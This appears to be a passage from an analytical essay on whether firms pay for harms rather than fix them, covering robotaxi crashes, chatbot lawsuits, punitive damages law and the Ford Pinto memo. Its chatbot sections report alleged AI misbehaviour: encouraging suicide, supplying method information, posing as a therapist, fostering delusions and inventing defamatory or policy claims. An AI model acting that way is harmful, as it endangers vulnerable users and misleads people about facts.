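California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, partly by showing officials a video that stopped before the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators but had internet trouble. They never mentioned the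 dragging aloud, although more than a hundred people at Cruise already knew about it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had meant to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

Press reports put the settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million. Cruise paid smaller fines of $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. But it also stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned and it cut about 900 jobs. GM recorded roughly $500 million in restructuring charges at Cruise for the end of 2023, at least forty times the reported settlement.

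In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM had spent most of that before the crash, so the crash does not account for the whole sum. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, but the business was in a poor position to compete because its cars had been off the road for months.

Cruise's repair was fairly simple, a November 2023 recall of 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision. Telling regulators on the first day about the dragging would have cost nothing and might have saved the permits. In the break-even formula, the damage from losing the permits belongs to v, the costs per injury other than payouts. For Cruise, these costs were far larger than the payout. A driverless service needs a permit that the state can suspend within weeks. Tesla can sell Autopilot and FSD without one because a human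 driver remains in charge, so a single crash is much less likely to close its business.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, a robotaxi company with the same parent as Google, has published the most detailed evidence that a driverless car can injure fewer people than human drivers do. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its crashes with those of human drivers in a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Their data covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They compared these with ordinary vehicles on surface streets in the same areas and adjusted for where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

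Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. It had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths, but there were so few of these that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%. Waymo later extended its public data to 96 million miles, through June 2025, and reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury.

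Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, studied liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in 2024. They built the comparison from more than 500,000 claims against human drivers, who had driven over 200 billion miles:

| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
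| Damage to property | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Injury to people | 2 | 26 | 92% |

The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with human drivers in cars from recent model years. These figures count liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes in which Waymo was plainly the victim. They would understate the harm if people injured by robotaxis filed claims less often than people injured by human drivers, but they seem more likely to file claims more often, because a robotaxi company is easy to identify and able to pay.

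Critics point out that Waymo employees wrote or helped to write both studies. The researchers also had to estimate how many crashes involving human drivers never reach the police, and they used a federal estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, an 80% reduction would still be about 71%, so the estimate cannot account for most of the reduction.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. In earlier simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona, Waymo's researchers compared its system with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Waymo's system avoided 75% of the collisions, and the modeled driver avoided 62.5%. This is encouraging, but it comes from few simulated crashes.

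The data are too limited to show much about deaths. About 1.26 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 96 million miles of average driving would involve roughly one death. Waymo would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national average. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has repeatedly warned against claiming that robotaxis save lives before they have driven far enough to show it.

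### When the product is safer than what it replaces

Suppose human drivers would injure a hundred people over some number of miles, and robotaxis would injure twenty. A city that kept robotaxis off the road until they injured nobody would cause eighty extra injuries over those miles. This is the best argument for tolerating some harm from an AI product. It is strongest when most of the people who would be hurt without the product are bystanders, such as pedestrians, because the benefit then goes to the same kind of people who bear the risk.

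The argument supports allowing robotaxis, but it doesn't excuse the company from preventing the remaining twenty injuries. If each injury causes a $5 million loss and a $2 million fix would prevent five of them, the company should make the fix however badly people drive. Waymo had to make such a fix in 2025, after Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses. The company recalled its software that December. The fault needed fixing even though nobody had been hurt and the company's average was still excellent.

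The result also depends on what the product replaces. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride may increase danger, since buses are safer than cars. Tesla and its supporters make a similar argument about Autopilot when they warn that large verdicts will discourage safety technology. Tesla said the Florida verdict "only works to set back automotive safety". But the plaintiffs wanted Autopilot with a driver monitor and limits on where it works, and a comparison with cars that lack Autopilot can't show whether those additions were worth their cost. Autopilot also needs an attentive driver, so its crash record partly reflects who uses it and on which roads.

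Liability can nevertheless put a safer product at a disadvantage. Many human drivers have little insurance and few assets, so their victims often recover only part of their losses. If human drivers paid an average of $30,000 for each of the hundred injuries, they would pay $3 million in total. A robotaxi company that paid $300,000 for each of its twenty would pay $6 million, twice as much for a fifth as many injuries. Lowering the company's payouts would remove the imbalance but weaken its reason to prevent the remaining twenty injuries. Requiring human drivers to carry more insurance would reduce the imbalance without that drawback, but it would make driving more expensive for the people who can least afford it.

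## What do the chatbot cases show?

Waymo can compare its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers, but chatbot companies have no similar measure of injuries or deaths among their users. The closest is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT in a given week.

### Distress among ChatGPT's users

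ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI released these estimates in October 2025, so very small shares represent a lot of people:

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

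Some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, and that catching most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of users were planning suicide, and the detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, the same share that OpenAI reports, but 40% of those 1.2 million people would be wrongly flagged.

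Even a correctly flagged conversation doesn't show that the product caused harm. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many of them would probably have mentioned their plans to it. If ChatGPT raised or lowered users' risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, and OpenAI's estimates are compatible with either. A company could still be liable for deaths its chatbot caused even if the chatbot prevented more, just as a robotaxi company has to answer for the people its cars injure.

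OpenAI published how far the share of real conversations in which ChatGPT responds badly fell after an update to GPT-5, the default model at the time, but not the share itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October. Compared with the 15 August version, the rate of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards dropped by an estimated 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 65% in those about other mental health problems, and 80% in those suggesting emotional reliance. Readers can't convert these percentages into numbers of people without a starting rate. If 3% of the 1.2 million people in the first row had received a poor response each week before the update, the number would have fallen from 36,000 to 12,600.

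OpenAI did give absolute rates for its tests, which consist of conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them:

| Test of more than 1,000 hard conversations | Acceptable responses before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Other mental health problems | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

An automated grader produced these scores. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older one, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. So the error rate in this area depends partly on who is grading.

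The update shows that a large improvement was possible within about seven weeks of the August version. OpenAI has not said what the update cost. More than 170 clinicians helped over several months, and if each had worked a hundred hours at $200 an hour, their time would have cost $3.4 million. Engineering and computing would add to that, but if a life is valued at $13 million, preventing a few deaths could easily make the work worthwhile for society. OpenAI might not recover the cost in avoided settlements, however, because most families never sue.

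In May 2026, OpenAI described a further change that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. According to OpenAI, users in internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without the summaries. If so, this safeguard drives away few users, unlike the filters that make a model refuse harmless questions about biology.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

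Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, became dependent on the app and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had close ties to the company and now employs both founders. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the case, said the evidence included a chatbot that posed as a licensed therapist and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The legal claims included negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death. According to Tech Policy Press' summary of the complaint, *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, Garcia also alleged that the company knew its design would harm a significant number of minors.

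Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars such claims, as it has barred similar ones against other media. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory. FIRE also points out that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately against such a ruling.

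No higher court reviewed it, because on 7 January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle. They also settled four other families' cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expected lengthy litigation over the remaining legal questions.

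The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the settlement's terms. But in February an Orlando law firm asked the court for contingency fees from the settlement, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. A contingency fee is a share of what the client receives, so the agreement apparently included money. A former attorney called the firm's claim to a share "baseless", and the judge ordered the firm to produce supporting documents.

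### Did Character.AI fix the app before it paid?

The dates are clearer than the terms:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; Character.AI announces pop-ups that direct users to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | More families sue |
| May 2025 | The court lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
| September 2025 | Further suits over suicides; Garcia testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
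| October 2025 | Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| Late November 2025 | The ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | The defendants agree to settle five cases |

Character.AI made its main changes after Setzer's death and the first lawsuit, but before it agreed to pay. This order rules out the simplest version of paying instead of fixing, in which a company settles and leaves the product unchanged.

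It is harder to tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the changes. Senate Democrats were also investigating Character.AI's safety practices in 2025 (Duffy, 2026, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*). The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban.

The ban could have made financial sense without any pressure from regulators. The company said in 2025 that it had about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than a tenth of them gave an age under 18. If two million minors each brought in $5 of profit a year, banning them from the main feature would cost at most $10 million a year. If defending and settling a lawsuit over a child's death cost $5 million, the ban would pay for itself by preventing two such lawsuits a year. The profit and legal costs here are invented, but five families settled at the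 same time, and others had sued or might sue.

The delay in adding the pop-ups is harder to defend. They presumably cost very little, and a chatbot company could have expected some teenagers to talk about suicide. If they prevented even one death in several years, they were worth having from the start. Character.AI may have failed to anticipate the danger, or given it low priority because nobody had sued. No public evidence shows which explanation is right, and because of the settlement, no trial will bring any out.

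Other fixes would have interfered with what people liked about the app. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts believe human-like chatbots, long conversations and memory of personal details encourage users to form emotional bonds. An app for talking to fictional characters can't remove all three and keep most of its customers. Banning minors protects the users who are probably most vulnerable, provided they don't lie about their age, and lets the company keep these features for adults. The ban doesn't protect adults who become dependent on a character.

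After the settlement, Character.AI and the families' law firm said they would keep working together on young people's safety, ABC 17 News reported. The company filed for bankruptcy nine months later, which limits what plaintiffs can make it do through further claims.

### The families suing OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing, and that the company weakened a safeguard before releasing GPT-4o. If they could prove this last claim, their case would resemble those in which a firm chose not to use an available precaution.

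OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said that Raine had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had evaded ChatGPT's safeguards by pretending to write about a character. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than a hundred times, and that he had broken the company's terms of service. The defence about earlier suicidal thoughts disputes whether ChatGPT caused his death. His parents have an unusual advantage on that question because they found the conversations on his phone. Most relatives of a dead user would have to get such records from the company.

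OpenAI changed ChatGPT while contesting the Raines' lawsuit. On 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to route sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. The company said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may have affected only the timing of the announcement. The GPT-5 update followed a month later. OpenAI has announced no settlement with the Raines, and their case continues.

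Many other people have sued since. Stan counted more than twenty lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June 2026. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more:

- The family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, alleges that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They say he had no history of mental health problems, which, if true, would deprive OpenAI of one of its defences in the Raine case.
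- Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege in separate suits that months of conversation with ChatGPT caused them to become psychotic. Both are recovering.

Tech Justice Law expects these cases to join the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, where one judge can handle the steps they share, such as the disclosure of OpenAI's internal documents. This makes each claim cheaper to bring. If OpenAI settles the first few cases in secret, the remaining plaintiffs may already have much of the evidence.

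Victims who never used ChatGPT face a further obstacle. A woman is suing OpenAI in a Florida federal court over an April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. If courts accept such arguments, OpenAI will have little financial reason to prevent violence against third parties, apart from its reputation and the threat of action by a state.

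### The states suing OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general also wants to hold Altman personally liable, and Stan puts the potential penalties in the billions of dollars. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight separate suits contain large identical passages.

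The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples of unsafe behavior include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that its protections for users of different ages lead the industry, and that it wants to work with the states on policies for all AI companies.

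State suits could affect OpenAI's incentives more than their number suggests. A family has to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, but a state suing over misleading claims generally has to prove only that the company misled consumers, and it can ask for a penalty for each violation. It can therefore act on behalf of people whose losses are too small for them to sue. But a company can avoid further penalties for misleading claims either by making the product safer or by saying less about how safe it is.

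AI companies have lost one possible defence, at least in early rulings. Section 230, a 1996 American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Stan, courts have refused to apply it to chatbots, whose words come from the company's own system.

None of these rulings decided who was to blame for an injury, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have found a chatbot maker liable for a death or for a physical or psychological injury. Garcia and the four related cases settled without any admission of liability. Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* noted in mid-2026 that nobody had been found liable in the remaining Character.AI cases, and the suits against OpenAI are pending. A chatbot company therefore has no verdict or published settlement from which to estimate its payout for a death.

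### Cheap errors

Much smaller errors have produced clearer results. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but the airline refused because its real policy did not allow applications after travel, and offered a $200 coupon instead.

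In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees. An employee had told Moffatt a year before the decision that the airline would update the chatbot. By the time the decision became news in February 2024, reporters could no longer find the chatbot on the website.

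Such a small claim was worth bringing mainly because the tribunal's fee was only C$125 and Moffatt needed no lawyer. Most misled customers would probably have taken the coupon or given up. Suppose one in a hundred had claimed and won the same amount. For every hundred customers, the airline would have paid C$812 and kept about C$64,000 in fares that its chatbot had said it would refund, though some of those customers might have bought the full-price ticket anyway. An error that brings in money can therefore be profitable to leave alone even if fixing it costs nothing. There is no evidence that Air Canada reasoned this way, and since one wrong answer about one policy is easy to correct, even mild concern for its reputation would make the repair worthwhile.

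False statements about real people are harder to correct. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained in 2024 that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He sued Meta in April 2025 for more than $5 million. By then Meta had tried to stop the chatbot from discussing him, but a senior executive, Joel Kaplan, apologised publicly and conceded that this had not solved the underlying problem. They settled in August 2025. Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI, and neither side said whether Meta had paid him.

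Blocking one person's name costs very little, but it helps only that person. A chatbot that produces false claims that Starbuck committed crimes could do the same to someone with no audience, who may never find out. To protect everyone, Meta would have to make its model produce fewer false claims, which is much harder. When it settled, Meta said it had made great progress on accuracy, so it may have been doing both.

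Defamation claims also fail quite easily. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters had suffered no loss.

### Which harms fit the pattern?

The teenage suicide cases do not fit the pattern of paying for harms instead of preventing them well. Character.AI changed its app before it settled, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT without having settled with the Raines. Both companies faced news coverage, hearings in Congress and suits by states, a threat far greater than the likely payout to one family. In the break-even formula, these costs make v so large that a low claim rate hardly matters. But the companies acted after deaths had become public, and outsiders can't tell whether they stopped at the point where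 further safety would have cost more than it was worth.

False statements about individuals are a better example of a harm that a firm may find cheaper to settle than to prevent. The cheapest response is to satisfy the person who complains, by blocking their name or perhaps paying them, and to leave reducing the tendency to invent facts until later models. Far fewer people complain than a chatbot could describe falsely.

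Firms should be most likely to pay for harms instead of preventing them when the harms are small financial losses, because few victims would find a claim worthwhile. Moffatt's case is weak evidence for this, since the airline apparently withdrew the chatbot. Unchallenged errors would be better evidence, but there are no lawsuits over them to study.

For delusions and dependence among adults, however, OpenAI has so far denied liability rather than paying, and its defence will be strong wherever a user was already ill. By its own measurements, it has also reduced these harms. But fixing emotional dependence may reduce the time people spend with the product. A company that wins most of these cases would save little in payouts by making the fix and might lose revenue, so it would have to care about its users or its reputation to go further.

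All these examples became public because somebody sued or complained, and publicity gives a company a reason to fix its product. The known cases therefore probably make fixes look more common than they are. A fairer test would count how many hazards companies fixed among those they had measured but nobody had sued over. OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance come fairly close to providing that evidence, but they cover one company and begin only after the first families had sued.

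## Can punitive damages make paying dearer than fixing?

The chatbot firm in the earlier example pays four cents for every dollar of harm it causes, because only one victim in ten is paid and the average payment is $2 million for a $5 million loss. Courts could close the gap by awarding far more to the few who sue. American courts would do this through punitive damages, which are awarded beyond the victim's loss, although judges and juries mostly think of them as punishment.

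### How large would they have to be?

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that to deter properly, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The right amount depends on that chance. Let H be the harm to each victim, q the claim rate and D the total damages that a successful claimant receives. The firm expects to pay q × D per injury, and this equals the harm when

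D = H ÷ q.

Compensation covers H, so punitive damages must cover the rest, which is (1 − q) ÷ q times compensation. For a loss of $5 million:

| Claim rate | Total damages needed | Punitive part | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million | 1 |
| 25% | $20 million | $15 million | 3 |
| 10% | $50 million | $45 million | 9 |
| 2% | $250 million | $245 million | 49 |

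The ratios are higher if compensation is less than the harm. With $2 million of compensation and a 10% claim rate, punitive damages would have to be $48 million, or 24 times compensation.

Far less in punitive damages would persuade the firm to buy a particular fix. The $50 million fix in the example prevents five paid claims a year, so the firm will buy it once the average payout exceeds $10 million. If one paid claim in 25 brought a $200 million punitive award, like the one against Tesla, the average payout would rise from $2 million to $10 million, the break-even point.

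A negligence rule can further reduce the punitive damages needed to make fixing cheaper than paying. Suppose courts would always find the firm careless without the fix and careful with it. The fix would then save the firm all ten paid claims a year, and it would be cheaper than paying once the average payout exceeded $5 million, so punitive damages of just over $3 million per claim would be enough. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) likewise finds that the best penalty isn't always the harm divided by the probability of punishment. It may be lower and is sometimes higher.

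The formula is hard for jurors to apply because they only see cases in which the firm was caught. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, says they should ask how likely detection was at the time the firm made its decision. Viscusi would also count secret settlements against a firm, since they make detection less likely. General Motors settled some claims over its faulty ignition switch confidentially. For thirteen deaths at $9.1 million each, the official value of a statistical life at the time, and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the formula gives a total of $1.18 billion.

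### What American courts allow

The US Supreme Court treats very large punitive awards as a violation of due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Torts*, Ira Gore had bought a new car with an undisclosed paint repair. BMW did not tell its dealers about repairs that cost less than 3% of a car's price. Gore had lost $4,000, but asked for $4 million because BMW had sold about a thousand such cars. The jury awarded him that amount, Alabama's highest court halved it, and the Supreme Court found even $2 million "grossly excessive".

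In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation. It set no fixed limit, but said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be valid, and that when compensation is already substantial, the limit might be an amount equal to it. Nine times compensation is therefore close to the most a court will usually accept. By the formula, that is enough only if compensation covers victims' losses and at least a tenth of victims are paid. If punitive damages only equal compensation, at least half of victims must be paid.

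An award of ten times the harm also raises a conflict of principle, because nine-tenths of it is for harm to victims who never sued. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case, though it may consider that harm when judging how blameworthy the conduct was. However, *Gore* allows a higher ratio when an injury is hard to detect, which is the situation Polinsky and Shavell have in mind.

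A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003). A motel had refused to pay an exterminator $500 to spray its rooms, and bedbugs bit two guests. Each received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, about 37 times as much. The court upheld the awards partly because most guests in that position would never sue.

Judges can also compare an award with the harm the conduct could have caused. Draft jury instructions by the Judicial Council of California (2007) cite the Supreme Court's example of a person who fires wildly into a crowd and damages only a pair of glasses. This comparison could matter when an AI system narrowly avoids a catastrophe too large for any firm to pay for.

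*Romo v. Ford Motor* shows how much the limits can reduce an award. After a Ford Bronco rolled over and killed three people, a California jury awarded $290 million in punitive damages. New guidance from the Supreme Court then required the California court to reconsider the award and the state's earlier decisions, and the court cut the award to about $23.7 million.

In *Johnson v. Ford*, the buyers of a used car lost $17,811.60 because Ford had concealed the car's history of transmission repairs. They argued that such concealment earned Ford millions of dollars a year in California, and a jury awarded them $10 million in punitive damages, 561 times their loss. Under the formula, that amount would be correct if about one cheated buyer in 560 were paid. The California Supreme Court held in 2005 that courts may consider how widespread and profitable a practice is, but may not use one case to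 take away the profits made from other customers. The final award was $175,000, just under ten times the loss, which gives a firm little reason to end a practice that earns millions.

### Florida's cap and the Tesla appeal

Many states have their own limits on punitive damages. Florida normally caps them at three times compensation. The cap rises to four times if the firm's only motive was unreasonable financial gain and its managers knew how dangerous the conduct was. Florida also generally allows only one punitive award for the same course of conduct. That rule prevents a firm from paying repeatedly for the same absent victims, but one modest award can also protect the firm from later ones.

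The parties to the Tesla appeal disagree about whether the cap multiplies the plaintiffs' full losses of $129 million or only Tesla's $42.6 million share. The $200 million punitive award is less than three times the larger figure and more than three times the smaller one. In a motion to the trial court, Tesla argued that Florida law allows no punitive damages in this case, that the cap applies to Tesla's own share if it does, and that due process limits the award to an amount equal to that share. The possible results are far apart:

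| Result of the appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total | Claim rate at which Tesla would bear the full harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award stands | $200 million | $243 million | 18% |
| Three times Tesla's share | $128 million | $170 million | 25% |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $43 million | $85 million | 50% |
| No punitive damages | 0 | $43 million | 100% |

The last column treats Tesla's share of the losses as the harm it caused. The claim rate for Autopilot crashes is unknown. A fatal crash is hard to miss, which suggests a high rate and a small multiplier. But the dispute over missing crash data shows how hard such a case can be to prove, so some families may give up.

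Opponents of the award mostly make a different argument. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Courts treat reprehensibility as central, but for deterrence alone it matters much less than the chance of escaping liability. The calculation already excludes the driver's share.

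The Eleventh Circuit, which will decide the appeal, has enforced state caps before. In a dispute over an Alabama housing development, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) left many punitive awards in place but reversed a few that appeared to exceed the state's limit.

Plaintiffs in Florida must also show evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence before they can ask a jury for punitive damages, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, a commentary from the defence side. Jeremy Banner's widow, who sued Tesla over his death in an Autopilot crash, did not meet this requirement. In February 2025 an appeals court ruled that she had not shown that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury, as Capriel (2025) reported in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. Five months later, the jury in the Key Largo case awarded punitive damages over the same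 technology.

Some legislators want to restrict these awards further. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) that a Florida bill to limit punitive damages against makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026. Its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### The Pinto memo

The best-known story of a firm that preferred paying for deaths to fixing its product concerns the Ford Pinto. It is partly a legend. In 1973 two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, compared the costs and benefits of a change that would reduce fuel leaks when vehicles rolled over. Ford wanted the figures because federal regulators were considering a new safety standard. Mother Jones (1977), a magazine that campaigned against the Pinto, published them:

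| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The 12.5 million vehicles were roughly a year's sales by all manufacturers in the United States, not just Ford's Pintos. The calculation also counts every death at the full $200,000, even where the family would never sue. It therefore can't be an estimate of what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits. Viscusi writes that Ford took the $200,000 from typical court awards, while others trace it to an estimate by the federal regulator. In both accounts, the figure mostly represented lost income.

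The change looked too expensive because the analysis valued a life at only about $200,000. At about $690,000 per death prevented, it would have been worth its cost. The Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million in 2013, which equals about $1.7 million in 1973 prices. People were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but the true value was probably still well above $200,000.

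The lawsuit that made the memo famous concerned a different kind of accident. In 1972 a new Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and badly burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. After a six-month trial, the jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

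In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced punitive award of $3.5 million. The court reasoned that compensation alone may not deter a manufacturer, which may find it more profitable to treat compensation as a cost of doing business than to fix a defect. But the award was small for a firm of Ford's size and only 1.4 times Grimshaw's compensation.

In 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz published *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, which explained what the memo was for and how dangerous the car was. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports Schwartz's figures. The Pinto's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for subcompact cars in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. Each year there were 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos, compared with 7.3 per million for all small cars. WardsAuto, a trade publication that had repeated the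 legend, later told its readers that Schwartz had found 27 deaths, far fewer than the thousands some people imagined.

The Pinto did worse on deaths in rear-end collisions with fire, with a rate from 1975 to 1980 about 22% above that of comparable cars. That comparison is flawed, partly because it includes the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank in the back to rupture. But the Pinto also failed rear-impact tests that the Chevrolet Vega passed, and in 1978 Ford agreed to fit a longer filler pipe and a plastic shield for the tank. So the Pinto was a fairly ordinary small car with a specific weakness that Ford could have corrected earlier.

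### Do juries punish firms for doing the calculation?

The memo taught companies that a written comparison of costs and lives can look terrible in court. Viscusi tested whether it also makes juries harsher. In an experiment published in 2000 as *Corporate Risk Analysis*, 489 people eligible for jury service read about a carmaker that had not changed a dangerous electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Each participant read one version of the story and decided whether to add punitive damages. A sequel with 206 people tested two more versions:

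| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, as in court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as regulators did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer that the company did not use (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation that such studies had improved safety elsewhere (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

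The company that used the regulators' value of $3 million per life faced the largest award, even though its decision passed their test. The safety improvement would have cost $40 million, and regulators would have valued the ten lives at $30 million. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated $3 million as a number they had to exceed to make the company care more about safety.

These medians would give a company a strong reason not to investigate. Suppose all ten families sued and each received $800,000 plus the median punitive award. A company that had done no analysis would pay $18 million, less than half the price of the fix, while one that had used the regulators' method would pay $108 million. A company that did not intend to make the fix could therefore save $90 million by not doing the calculation, or by leaving no record of it. But a company that avoids such studies may miss repairs that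 would save it money.

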